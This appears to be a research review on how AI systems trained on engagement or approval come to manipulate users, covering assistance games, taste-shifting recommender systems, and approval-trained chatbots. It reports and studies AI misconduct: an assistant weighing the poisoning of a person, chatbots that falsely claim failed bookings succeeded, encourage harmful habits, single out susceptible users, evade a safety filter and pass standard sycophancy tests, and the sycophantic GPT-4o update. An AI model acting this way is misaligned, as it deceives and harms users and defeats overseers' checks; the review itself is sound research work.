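Suppose that an assistant is 70% sure which type its own person wants, and only that type is useful to her. It has the ingredients for ten doses, and poisoning the other person would free enough for two more. Without the shared prior that both people want the same type, poisoning him raises the expected number of useful doses from 10 × 0.7 = 7 to 12 × 0.7 = 8.4. With that prior, the assistant can learn the type by listening to him and make ten useful doses, so it leaves him alone. But if its own person has already made it 95% sure, poisoning him yields 12 × 0.95 = 11.4 useful doses, which is better than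 ten. Even with the prior, the assistant leaves him alone only while it is less than about 83% sure.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this objection in a comment on the post. He pointed out that an assistant eventually learns as much as it can about the reward and then starts manipulating. He was also wary of building in an assumption that may be false, especially for a temporary benefit. Ward had already listed both problems, along with others. Threatening someone can reveal what they want, so an assistant that values information may have a reason to make threats. It might also use the person as an "information pump", interrogating them for everything they know about their own preferences.

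Ward also proves that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way at all, and its choice of behaviour doesn't depend on what the person wants, then the person's behaviour contains no information about their wants. An observer faces the same difficulty even when nobody has manipulated the person, if it can't rule out that someone has. Real manipulators have less power than this, so the observer would usually lose less information. An observer that knew whom the manipulator could influence most easily, and in what ways, could still learn something.

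In his reply to Shah, Ward wasn't sure that he endorsed the shared value prior, but he thought it was the right type of solution because it changes the conditions of training to encourage cooperation. He hadn't found a more robust solution, and suspected that in a world with many agents, they will simply have incentives to manipulate each other. He suggested that an assistant might stay uncertain for longer about what a person wants if she is also unsure, or if her wants change over time.

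## Recommender systems that shift their users' tastes

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees, and its designers usually score it by engagement, such as clicks, likes or time spent. The system can raise its score by learning what people like and showing it to them. It can also do so by changing what they like, because some tastes are stronger, more predictable or easier to satisfy than others.

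How much a recommender system gains from changing its users' tastes depends on how far ahead it optimises. Suppose a left-leaning user clicks on 40% of the left-wing articles she sees and 10% of the right-wing ones. Each right-wing article annoys her and makes her two percentage points more likely to click on any left-wing article she sees later. Showing her a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one therefore loses 0.3 of an expected click now and adds 0.02 for each later left-wing article, so it increases total clicks only if the system counts more than 15 later recommendations. A system that optimises only for the next click will never do this, and gets an expected 12 clicks from 30 left-wing articles. A system that plans all 30 recommendations does better by starting with seven right-wing articles, which make the user more partisan and raise the expected total to 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.54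 = 13.12 clicks.

A recommender system that predicts only the next click can still change its users' tastes. If users come to like whatever they see often, a left-leaning user who is shown left-wing articles will move further left. But the system doesn't choose the articles to cause that shift, so it won't give up clicks now to produce it. Companies have nevertheless moved towards systems that optimise over longer periods. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) notes that YouTube and Meta were among the companies that had trained recommenders by reinforcement learning, with large gains in performance.

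### How training can expose a hidden incentive

A short horizon protects against manipulation less reliably than it seems to. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive "hidden" when a learning system behaves as if the incentive were absent. They showed that changing the training method can make a system act on a hidden incentive, even if the designers don't change the score.

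The method they tested, population-based training, trains many learners side by side and at regular intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner may adjust itself only to improve its next prediction. But the method compares learners over a longer period than a single prediction, so a learner that happens to have made its users more predictable will score better, and the method will copy it.

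They first tried this in a simple game, a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more now, while cooperating adds a full point to the next reward. An agent that counts only the present reward should defect, and agents with ordinary training did. With population-based training, many of them cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent comparisons. Even without population-based training, the standard Q-learning algorithm, set to ignore future rewards, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. It usually repeated its previous move, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the higher rewards from its earlier cooperation.

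Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service. They assumed that each article made users more interested in its topic, and that users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed the mix of users faster and changed users' interests both faster and more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up the whole audience. At equal accuracy, the recommenders with population-based training had shifted their users more than the ordinary ones when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. This suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive.

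As a remedy, the researchers moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from any change it made. This worked well in the game but not in the news simulation.

### A recommender that polarises first

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied a recommender designed to plan ahead. It recommended 30 articles to each of five simulated users, choosing each article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The most left-wing user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others, and the other users ranged from moderate left to strong right. When partisan users saw articles from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this rule, in much simplified form, on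 studies of polarisation on social media.

The system learned a routine for partisan users. It spent about the first quarter of a left-wing user's session recommending mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it recommended mostly right-wing articles, although they got few clicks. Then it switched to left-wing articles and got the extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and followed the same routine with users it had not been trained on. It gave the centrist user centrist articles, since it had no way to make that user more partisan.

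The polarising routine gained the algorithm very little. A crude policy did about as well by recommending at random for ten steps, then sticking to whichever source had earned the most clicks per article. Yet the algorithm learned the polarising routine each time the researchers retrained it. A designer therefore can't assume that a small incentive will have no effect on what an algorithm learns.

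Kasirzadeh and Evans also offer a test that separates a learned strategy from a side effect. By their definition, an algorithm exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend in a world where recommendations couldn't affect users' preferences. Researchers can simulate such a world, but no platform can train its algorithm on people whose preferences never respond to what they see.

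### Estimating the shift and penalising it

Carroll and colleagues wanted designers to predict how a recommender would change people before releasing it. Their method trains a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model estimates each user's current preferences and how those preferences are likely to change, so designers can simulate the same users under a new recommender. The designers have to supply a rule that links preferences to choices, because nobody can observe preferences directly.

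They then need a way to tell which changes are suspect. The paper doesn't try to define good changes. It uses two reference points that it considers fairly safe, namely the preferences users started with and those they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. The second of these is a stand-in for how people would change "naturally". The penalised recommender maximises

r(x, u_now) + r(x, u_start) + r(x, u_random),

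where x is the item the user chooses and r is how much she would value it with each set of preferences. This limits the system's influence without settling which changes are desirable.

In the test, simulated users adjusted their preferences towards whatever was convenient, given what they expected to see. With some preferences, they chose more predictably, so a recommender could engage them more.

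| Recommender | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By "natural" preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run engagement | **7.49** | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-run engagement, penalised | 5.28 | **6.21** | **4.57** | **16.05** |

The system that maximised long-run engagement drove users into one narrow range of tastes, where they engaged heavily with items they would earlier have found worthless. The short-sighted system shifted their tastes in the same direction, but less. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to both reference points. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30%, which a company might not accept. The penalised system unsurprisingly had the highest total, because the researchers trained it to maximise that total.

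The results for recommenders trained on the learned model of users are more informative. The penalised version again did far better, with a true total of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The model ranked the two correctly, but its error was larger for the unpenalised recommender, where a warning was most needed. It estimated that recommender's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. A designer who used the model to compare the recommenders would have chosen the better one, but might have been misled when using it to check whether a single recommender was safe.

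The "natural" reference point is also debatable. People who see random items are still influenced by them, and in this simulation they drifted in the opposite direction from the one the recommenders pushed them in. The penalty also discourages welcome changes that a random feed wouldn't produce.

All the results so far come from simulated users, and in each case the researchers wrote the rule for how recommendations change those users' tastes. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a system that optimises for the long run would act on its incentive. The simulations show that training can find and exploit such a rule, but evidence from real users is needed to learn whether people's tastes follow one.

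### What deployed feeds do to people

The strongest recent evidence that a deployed feed changes opinions comes from a 2023 experiment on X, formerly Twitter, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks and surveyed them before and after. A Nature Asia press release gives the number of participants as 4,965. Those who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their political opinions became more conservative. Among them, the share who prioritised issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration, rose by 4.7 percentage points, and the share who thought the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose by 5.5 points.

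Switching the algorithm off had little effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that it promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media, and that people who used it began to follow conservative activists. They kept following those activists after the algorithm was switched off, so they still saw the activists' posts. This may help explain why earlier experiments that switched off the algorithms on Meta's platforms found no political effects, since those users had already spent years with the algorithms.

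The X experiment found no detectable effect on which party people identified with. The University of St. Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift quickly, while deeper political identities take more than a few weeks to change.

Experiments on YouTube-style recommendations found much smaller effects. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), participants answered questions about politics. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned them a first video and a recommendation system that suggested what to watch next. Participants took another survey after five videos. The recommendations changed what people watched and for how long, but barely changed their attitudes. The first video did affect political moderates. Five videos are too few to show what years of viewing might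 do, and the researchers add that some people may be unusually susceptible.

The measured effect on users' feelings may also depend on when they are asked. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) asked Twitter users how they felt after reading each tweet. Tweets selected by the engagement-based algorithm left them warmer towards their own political side and colder towards the other than tweets from a chronological feed did. But the paper also cites an experiment by Guess and colleagues (2023), which found no significant effect on people's general feelings about each side between two weeks and three months after their Facebook and Instagram feeds were changed. A post can change how someone feels briefly without changing how they feel a month later. Ranking algorithms may also change what people write, which would affect everyone on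 a platform, including those whose own feed is chronological.

None of these results shows that a feed has learned to change people to engage them. Random assignment can measure how a feed affects its users, but not why the algorithm selected what they saw. A system that predicted clicks one at a time would promote activists' posts if those posts attracted clicks, regardless of their effect on users' opinions. A learned strategy of the kind Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated should leave evidence, because the system would give up clicks early to get more later. Investigators would still have to rule out harmless experimentation, since recommenders also show unpopular items to find out whether a user likes them.

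*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a lasting change in users' behaviour that the recommender had no strategy to bring about. In a large randomised experiment, a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from their new behaviour and rearranged their feeds, and they remained more engaged after the campaign ended. The recommender was adapting to a change caused by the campaign, but it could presumably amplify changes caused by its own recommendations in the same way. The paper also suggests that platforms could use such campaigns deliberately to discover preferences that users haven't yet shown.

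### Planning as if the user could not be changed

A designer could also remove the system's reason to change users, without measuring or penalising the change. The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues do this by leaving certain effects out of the system's calculations. The procedure has four steps:

1. Mark part of the user's state as delicate, such as her tastes, and call it Z. Leave everything else unmarked, such as how often she visits.
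2. Choose a default action and predict how Z would develop if the system took it. Call this Z_default.
3. For each available action a, predict the total reward as if Z would follow Z_default, while everything else responds to a as it really would.
4. Take the action with the highest predicted reward, observe what has actually happened to the user, and repeat.

An ordinary system chooses a to maximise E[𝒰(a, Z_a)], where 𝒰 is the total reward and Z_a is the taste the user would have if the system chose a. The path-specific system maximises E[𝒰(a, Z_default)] instead. Since a no longer affects the reward through Z, the system has no incentive to influence Z.

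Suppose a system recommends one video today and, if the user comes back, one tomorrow. She clicks on gardening videos half the time and on videos of political arguments 30% of the time. Recommending a gardening video doesn't change her tastes, and we treat it as the default action. Recommending a political argument today would make her slightly less likely to come back, but 90% likely to click on another if she does.

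| Today's video | Click today | Chance of return | Click tomorrow, if she returns | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | **0.95** |
| Political row | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | **1.02** | 0.70 |

The ordinary system shows her the row, which scores 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.02. The path-specific system calculates tomorrow's clicks as if her tastes hadn't changed, and on that basis its best option for tomorrow is another gardening video. The row then scores only 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.70, so the system shows her gardening. It still counts the effect on her chance of returning, because the designers didn't mark that as delicate.

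The system still responds to her tastes. If a friend gets her interested in politics overnight, it will observe this and recommend political videos. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the same behaviour with an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent earns a reward of 1 by taking a long path and 10 by taking a short one, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river, while a path-specific agent goes the long way round. If the path-specific agent knocks the person in by accident, it then takes the short path.

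They also tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, with users' interests marked as delicate. Over 100 runs, interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some, because the simulated users grew to like whatever they saw. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, so it changes their interests more than a random one does, even if it has no incentive to.

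For recommenders, the most important weakness of a path-specific system is that it can change users' tastes without aiming to. If the videos that best fit a user's present outlook would also radicalise her, the system will show them to her, because it chooses as if its recommendations could not affect her outlook. And because it starts from her current tastes at each new decision, it takes any accidental change as its new baseline. Using a model of her original tastes, as Everitt and colleagues proposed, would avoid this, but Kasirzadeh and Evans object that an outdated model would serve her badly if she developed an interest in politics on her own.

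The designers must also be able to identify the delicate state from behaviour. Experiments alone can't establish the effects the method needs over more than one time step, so Farquhar and colleagues rely on simulation or further assumptions. A platform would probably have to use a learned model of its users, with errors like those in Carroll and colleagues' test.

Finally, the method removes the incentive for good influence as well as bad. Suppose the second video is not a political row but an astronomy lecture that the user is unlikely to click on today but would give her a lasting interest in the subject. If the numbers are the same, the lecture also scores 0.70 and the system doesn't show it. The designers could exclude an interest in astronomy from the delicate state, but then they would be deciding which tastes to encourage, which they adopted the method to avoid.

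### Users who train the algorithm

Users can also influence the recommender. Many people skip videos they somewhat like because they don't want to be shown many more like them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worth the effort for people whose behaviour doesn't match their interests. In his model, a deliberate "system 2" decides whether to engage with an item, but an impulsive "system 1" decides for how long. The algorithm optimises for time spent and learns about the user only from whether she engages.

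One of his examples is a user who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. The songs keep her listening longer, so the algorithm prefers to play them. Let calm music be worth r_b to her and the singer r_a, which is smaller, and let γ be the weight she gives to the next item relative to the present one. If she always accepts the singer, she gets r_a / (1 − γ) in total. If she refuses once, she gets nothing for that item, but the algorithm learns what kind of user she is and plays calm music from then on, which is worth γr_b / (1 − γ). Refusing is better if γ is greater than r_a / r_b. In terms of how far ahead she looks, which Shirali measures as 1 / (1 − γ), the condition is

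1 / (1 − γ) > r_b / (r_b − r_a).

If calm music is worth 10 to the user and the singer is worth 8, she has to look more than five items ahead to turn the singer down. If the singer is worth 9.5, she has to look more than 20 ahead. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead keeps accepting the singer, and her losses grow for as long as she listens, whereas a more far-sighted user loses only once.

This threshold applies when too few other users share her interests. If enough of them do, it takes less to change what the algorithm plays, and she can steer it without looking so far ahead. A longer horizon for the algorithm can also help her. It then gives more weight to later losses in engagement, so even slight reluctance from her can change what it plays.

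Platforms could make steering easier by adding a button that takes a little effort to press. The effort makes the signal credible, and the listener no longer has to stop playing the singer completely to send it. In the example, if she would listen to the singer for twice as long as to calm music, and pressing the button lowers her payoff by 1, the threshold falls from 5 items to 3.5.

Shirali's results are mathematical, and he doesn't test them on real users. He assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves. He also assumes that a user's interests stay fixed during a session, so his model doesn't cover a feed that gradually makes a user stop caring about calm music. The model does apply beyond feeds, for example to a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays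 their progress. A patient who wants to get better would have to turn down some of that comfort early on, when she may need it most.

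## Chatbots trained on users' approval

A chatbot can tell each user whatever that user would most like to hear, because it writes its own replies, whereas a recommender system can only choose among things other people have made. Developers also train chatbots partly on what people think of their replies, which makes pleasing replies more likely whether or not those replies help the user.

The training has several stages. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good replies. Next, the model writes replies to a large number of prompts, the developers score them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Many of these scores derive from human ratings. Because people can't rate every reply, developers usually train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which of two replies a human rater would choose.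 In the standard version, it gives each reply y to a prompt x a number r(x, y) such that

P(a rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]).

The chatbot then learns to write replies with a high r. The ratings are a satisfaction signal, and r is the satisfaction estimate that the chatbot optimises.

Training a chatbot on users' approval can turn a slight preference among raters into something the chatbot always does. If raters choose the more flattering of two replies 60% of the time, the preference model scores it ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the other. A chatbot that only maximised this score would flatter every user every time. Developers usually reduce this effect by penalising the chatbot for moving too far from the model it started as. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes the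 same problem when 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. Training on their averaged preferences produces a chatbot that is direct with everyone.

Developers have mostly paid annotators to rate chatbots' responses, but they can also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give. These ratings are free, and they measure something companies want for commercial reasons, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They could also help a chatbot adapt to individual users. But users, unlike annotators, have a stake in the conversation. Someone who asks whether he was right to shout at his brother may press thumbs-up because the chatbot took his side.

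### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what a chatbot learns when training rewards it directly for users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training, and gave it four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy conversations, users described a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence, and wanted encouragement to carry on.
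- In booking conversations, users asked for a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or ticket. The booking tool always returned an error, which the users couldn't see.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking or neglecting their medication. They made up their minds after the chatbot's first reply, then went on talking to it.
- In political conversations, users asked questions that revealed their own views.

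Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. For training, the researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from single replies labelled good or bad and so suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Each round had four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to a batch of simulated users.
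2. The users rate its replies, and each conversation gets the average of its ratings.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely.

The researchers repeated this with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

Before this training, the chatbot behaved almost entirely properly, except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds it was doing harm, and it became more extreme with further training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist who is addicted to lottery tickets asks whether she may take medication from work, sell it, and replace it when she wins. The trained chatbot calls the plan clever and tells her how to manage the stock so that nobody notices.

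In the booking conversations, the chatbot learned to hide the error by claiming that the booking had gone through, asking whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather, or requesting more details as if nothing had happened. In the advice conversations, it left out the risks, and users became much more likely to take the harmful step. The researchers had arranged for users who did so to have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. In the political conversations, the chatbot already agreed with users a good deal before training, and afterwards it agreed with even their most extreme views.

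The booking lie pleases the user by making him believe he has a ticket, like letting a patient think that her legs are recovering. In the therapy conversations, the user gets exactly the encouragement he asked for, but it is bad for him. A perfect measure of whether users got what they wanted would therefore catch the lie about the ticket but not the advice to the pharmacist.

### Singling out susceptible users

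Many real people who talk to a chatbot about their drinking would rate an honest answer higher. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy conversations with two kinds of user: susceptible users, whose profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and who rewarded it for encouraging their harmful habits, and users described as independent, who rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

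An example with invented ratings shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose that sound advice gets a 7 from ordinary users and a 3 from susceptible ones, while encouragement gets a 1 from ordinary users and a 9 from susceptible ones. With 2% of users susceptible, the average ratings are:

| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 9 = 1.16 |
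| Advises everyone soundly | 0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 3 = 6.92 |
| Encourages only the susceptible | 0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 9 = **7.04** |

Singling out the susceptible users raises the average by only 0.12, but no other use of these two replies scores higher. Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulated recommender likewise learned to polarise its users for a very small gain.

To do this, the chatbot has to tell susceptible users from others. With these ratings, encouragement raises its expected rating only if a user is more than 50% likely to be susceptible. A chatbot that starts by giving each user a 2% chance of being susceptible therefore needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among others. A profile describing the user as gullible is easily a strong enough clue. Williams and colleagues worried that this made the task too simple, so they removed the profiles. When the two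 kinds of user were hard to tell apart from their opening messages, the chatbot struggled in conversations with one reply but not in those with two. When the opening messages were identical, so that only the later conversation could reveal the difference, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

This complicates the case for personalised chatbots. Gârbacea argues that developers should train chatbots on individual preferences, because averaging serves people with minority tastes badly. She lists psychological manipulation among the dangers but thinks developers can manage it by keeping safety rules that apply to everyone. Williams and colleagues expect that a separate model for each user would make the targeting worse. If a user rewards encouragement to gamble, a model trained only on his ratings can learn to encourage him without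 any clues that identify him. Gârbacea's examples are mostly harmless preferences about length, formality and technical detail, and a developer could personalise those without letting a user's ratings decide whether the chatbot encourages his gambling. The proposal then depends on how well the common rules constrain the chatbot when a user's ratings reward breaking them.

### Safeguards that moved the problem

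Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm while still training on users' ratings. In one, they mixed examples from two standard safety datasets into every round of training. This did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. The examples presumably taught the chatbot how to handle the kinds of request they contained, but did not stop it from encouraging users who wanted encouragement.

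The other safeguard was a filter: a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged each conversation and removed harmful ones from the training data. The researchers tried a plain instruction to look for harm, a written list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the plainly harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

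Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to reveal the change. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original, and the one trained with 2% of users susceptible was indistinguishable from it. Adding safety data improved the scores but didn't stop the behaviour in the therapy conversations. A chatbot that has learned to exploit a certain kind of user has no occasion to misbehave in a test that doesn't include such users. The researchers therefore recommend inspecting conversations drawn from the same source as the training data, which usually only the developer can do.

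### What simulated users can establish

The experiment shows that training can find and exploit feedback that rewards harmful replies. It doesn't measure how many people give such feedback, because the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users. They acknowledge that the set-up is partly unrealistic, because real booking tools don't always fail and people who try something harmful don't reliably enjoy it. They argue that this matters less given the result for small minorities. If even a few real users reward harmful replies and the chatbot can recognise them, the average user's good sense doesn't protect those few.

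The chatbot might have learned to exploit quirks of the language model that played the users, though encouragement and false good news can also please real people. The result was not limited to one model, since harmful behaviour increased in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters. The conversations were very short, however. Training on conversations of up to ten turns became unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm, so the experiment doesn't show what a chatbot would learn from a relationship lasting months.

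*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with real people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on human ratings. Williams and colleagues report that the experiment found such training can lead models to mislead raters into accepting wrong answers to factual and coding questions. A rater who can't check a computer program has to judge it by whether it looks right, so training rewards whatever makes a program look right.

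Williams and colleagues think users should be easier to exploit than annotators. A chatbot generally has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. With a user, it can draw on the conversation and perhaps a stored profile. Annotators also see many more conversations than a user does, and may have instructions to check facts. Developers can dismiss careless annotators, but they have no such control over users who respond well to compliments.

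### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

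OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback for replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its fuller account of 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, adds that the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the users' ratings probably made sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. In some cases the model's memory of a user also made it worse, though OpenAI had no evidence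 that memory generally increases sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The model did well on the standard test questions, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had also given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It decided to go ahead because of their reaction, and later called that the wrong decision.

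That trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because it measured things like thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. When a model has been trained to earn thumbs-up ratings, a rise in those ratings shows that the training worked, but not that users are better off. The testers' vague unease was more informative because it didn't come from the measure that training was increasing.

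OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it is an early assessment of an update with many parts. Neither account includes results for the same model trained without the new ratings signal, so it's unclear how much of the flattery the signal caused. The episode does show that a leading company used thumbs-up ratings in training and that its widely used chatbot became more sycophantic at the same time.

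The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and a bad personality, as reasons to block a release even when user data look good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, invite volunteers to try some models early, and describe the known limitations of each update. It also said it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and let users choose among several default personalities, though a user who likes flattery could presumably choose a flattering one.

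### How often chatbots take the user's side

Researchers first measured sycophancy mainly as agreement with false statements, such as "Nice is the capital of France". A chatbot can also flatter someone while disagreeing with them. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers that she did what was right for her, it has contradicted her and told her what she hoped to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this social sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, and measure it as the share of replies that endorse what the user did, out of all replies that explicitly endorse it or decline to.

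Researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. On about 3,000 general requests for advice, the models endorsed users' actions 48% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed the actions described in 47% of about 6,500 statements about harmful behaviour, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

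The human figure for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers kept only posts where the forum condemned the poster. Any disagreement with the forum counts as sycophancy, even if it is reasonable. But occasional reasonable disagreement probably doesn't explain a rate as high as 51%, and the finding held up when the researchers used other people's judgements as the standard. The figures are for an earlier generation of models, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family.

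*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined real conversations from December 2025 with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for replies that could distort a user's view of reality. Severe cases, in which the chatbot confirms a delusion or makes things up, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. When the distortion was moderate or severe, Claude most often caused it by sycophantically agreeing with what the user already believed. The 0.076% rate can't be compared with Cheng and colleagues' percentages, because they chose questions that invite a chatbot to take sides, while much of Claude's ordinary traffic is about software, where there is less occasion to do so.

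### Whether people approve of what is good for them

If people gave lower ratings to flattery that harmed them, training on their ratings would correct the problem. Cheng and colleagues tested whether they do in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other whether participants thought a human or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

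Afterwards they rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic replies on these ratings, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, stated author varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
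| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. Those who had used the sycophantic version trusted the chatbot more and were about 13% more inclined to return to it. Many described it as objective or fair. Believing that an AI had written a reply made people trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on them. In letters to the other person in the dispute, half of the participants who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

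The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and included no neutral reply, so they don't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. For the live conversations, they deliberately asked for fairly minor conflicts in which it was unclear who was to blame, as they explain in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some participants may therefore have been in the right, in which case a chatbot that told them so was correct. Willingness to apologise is also an imperfect measure of welfare, since some people apologise too readily. Finally, participants gave all their ratings immediately afterwards, so the ratings can't show whether anyone later regretted the conversation.

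Sharma and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or have academic posts, studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week. They used language models to classify the conversations so that people didn't have to read them. They define a conversation as disempowering if it makes the user's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. Since they could rarely tell a user's values from a transcript, they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, for example when a user repeatedly asks the chatbot to decide whether her partner is a bad person.

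Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software. Signs that a user had actually come to believe something false appeared in 0.048% of all conversations. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then regretted it and told Claude that the words weren't really theirs. These figures are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

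The researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of potential and in every subject area. Conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs also scored above average. But users gave far fewer thumbs-up when they had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own.

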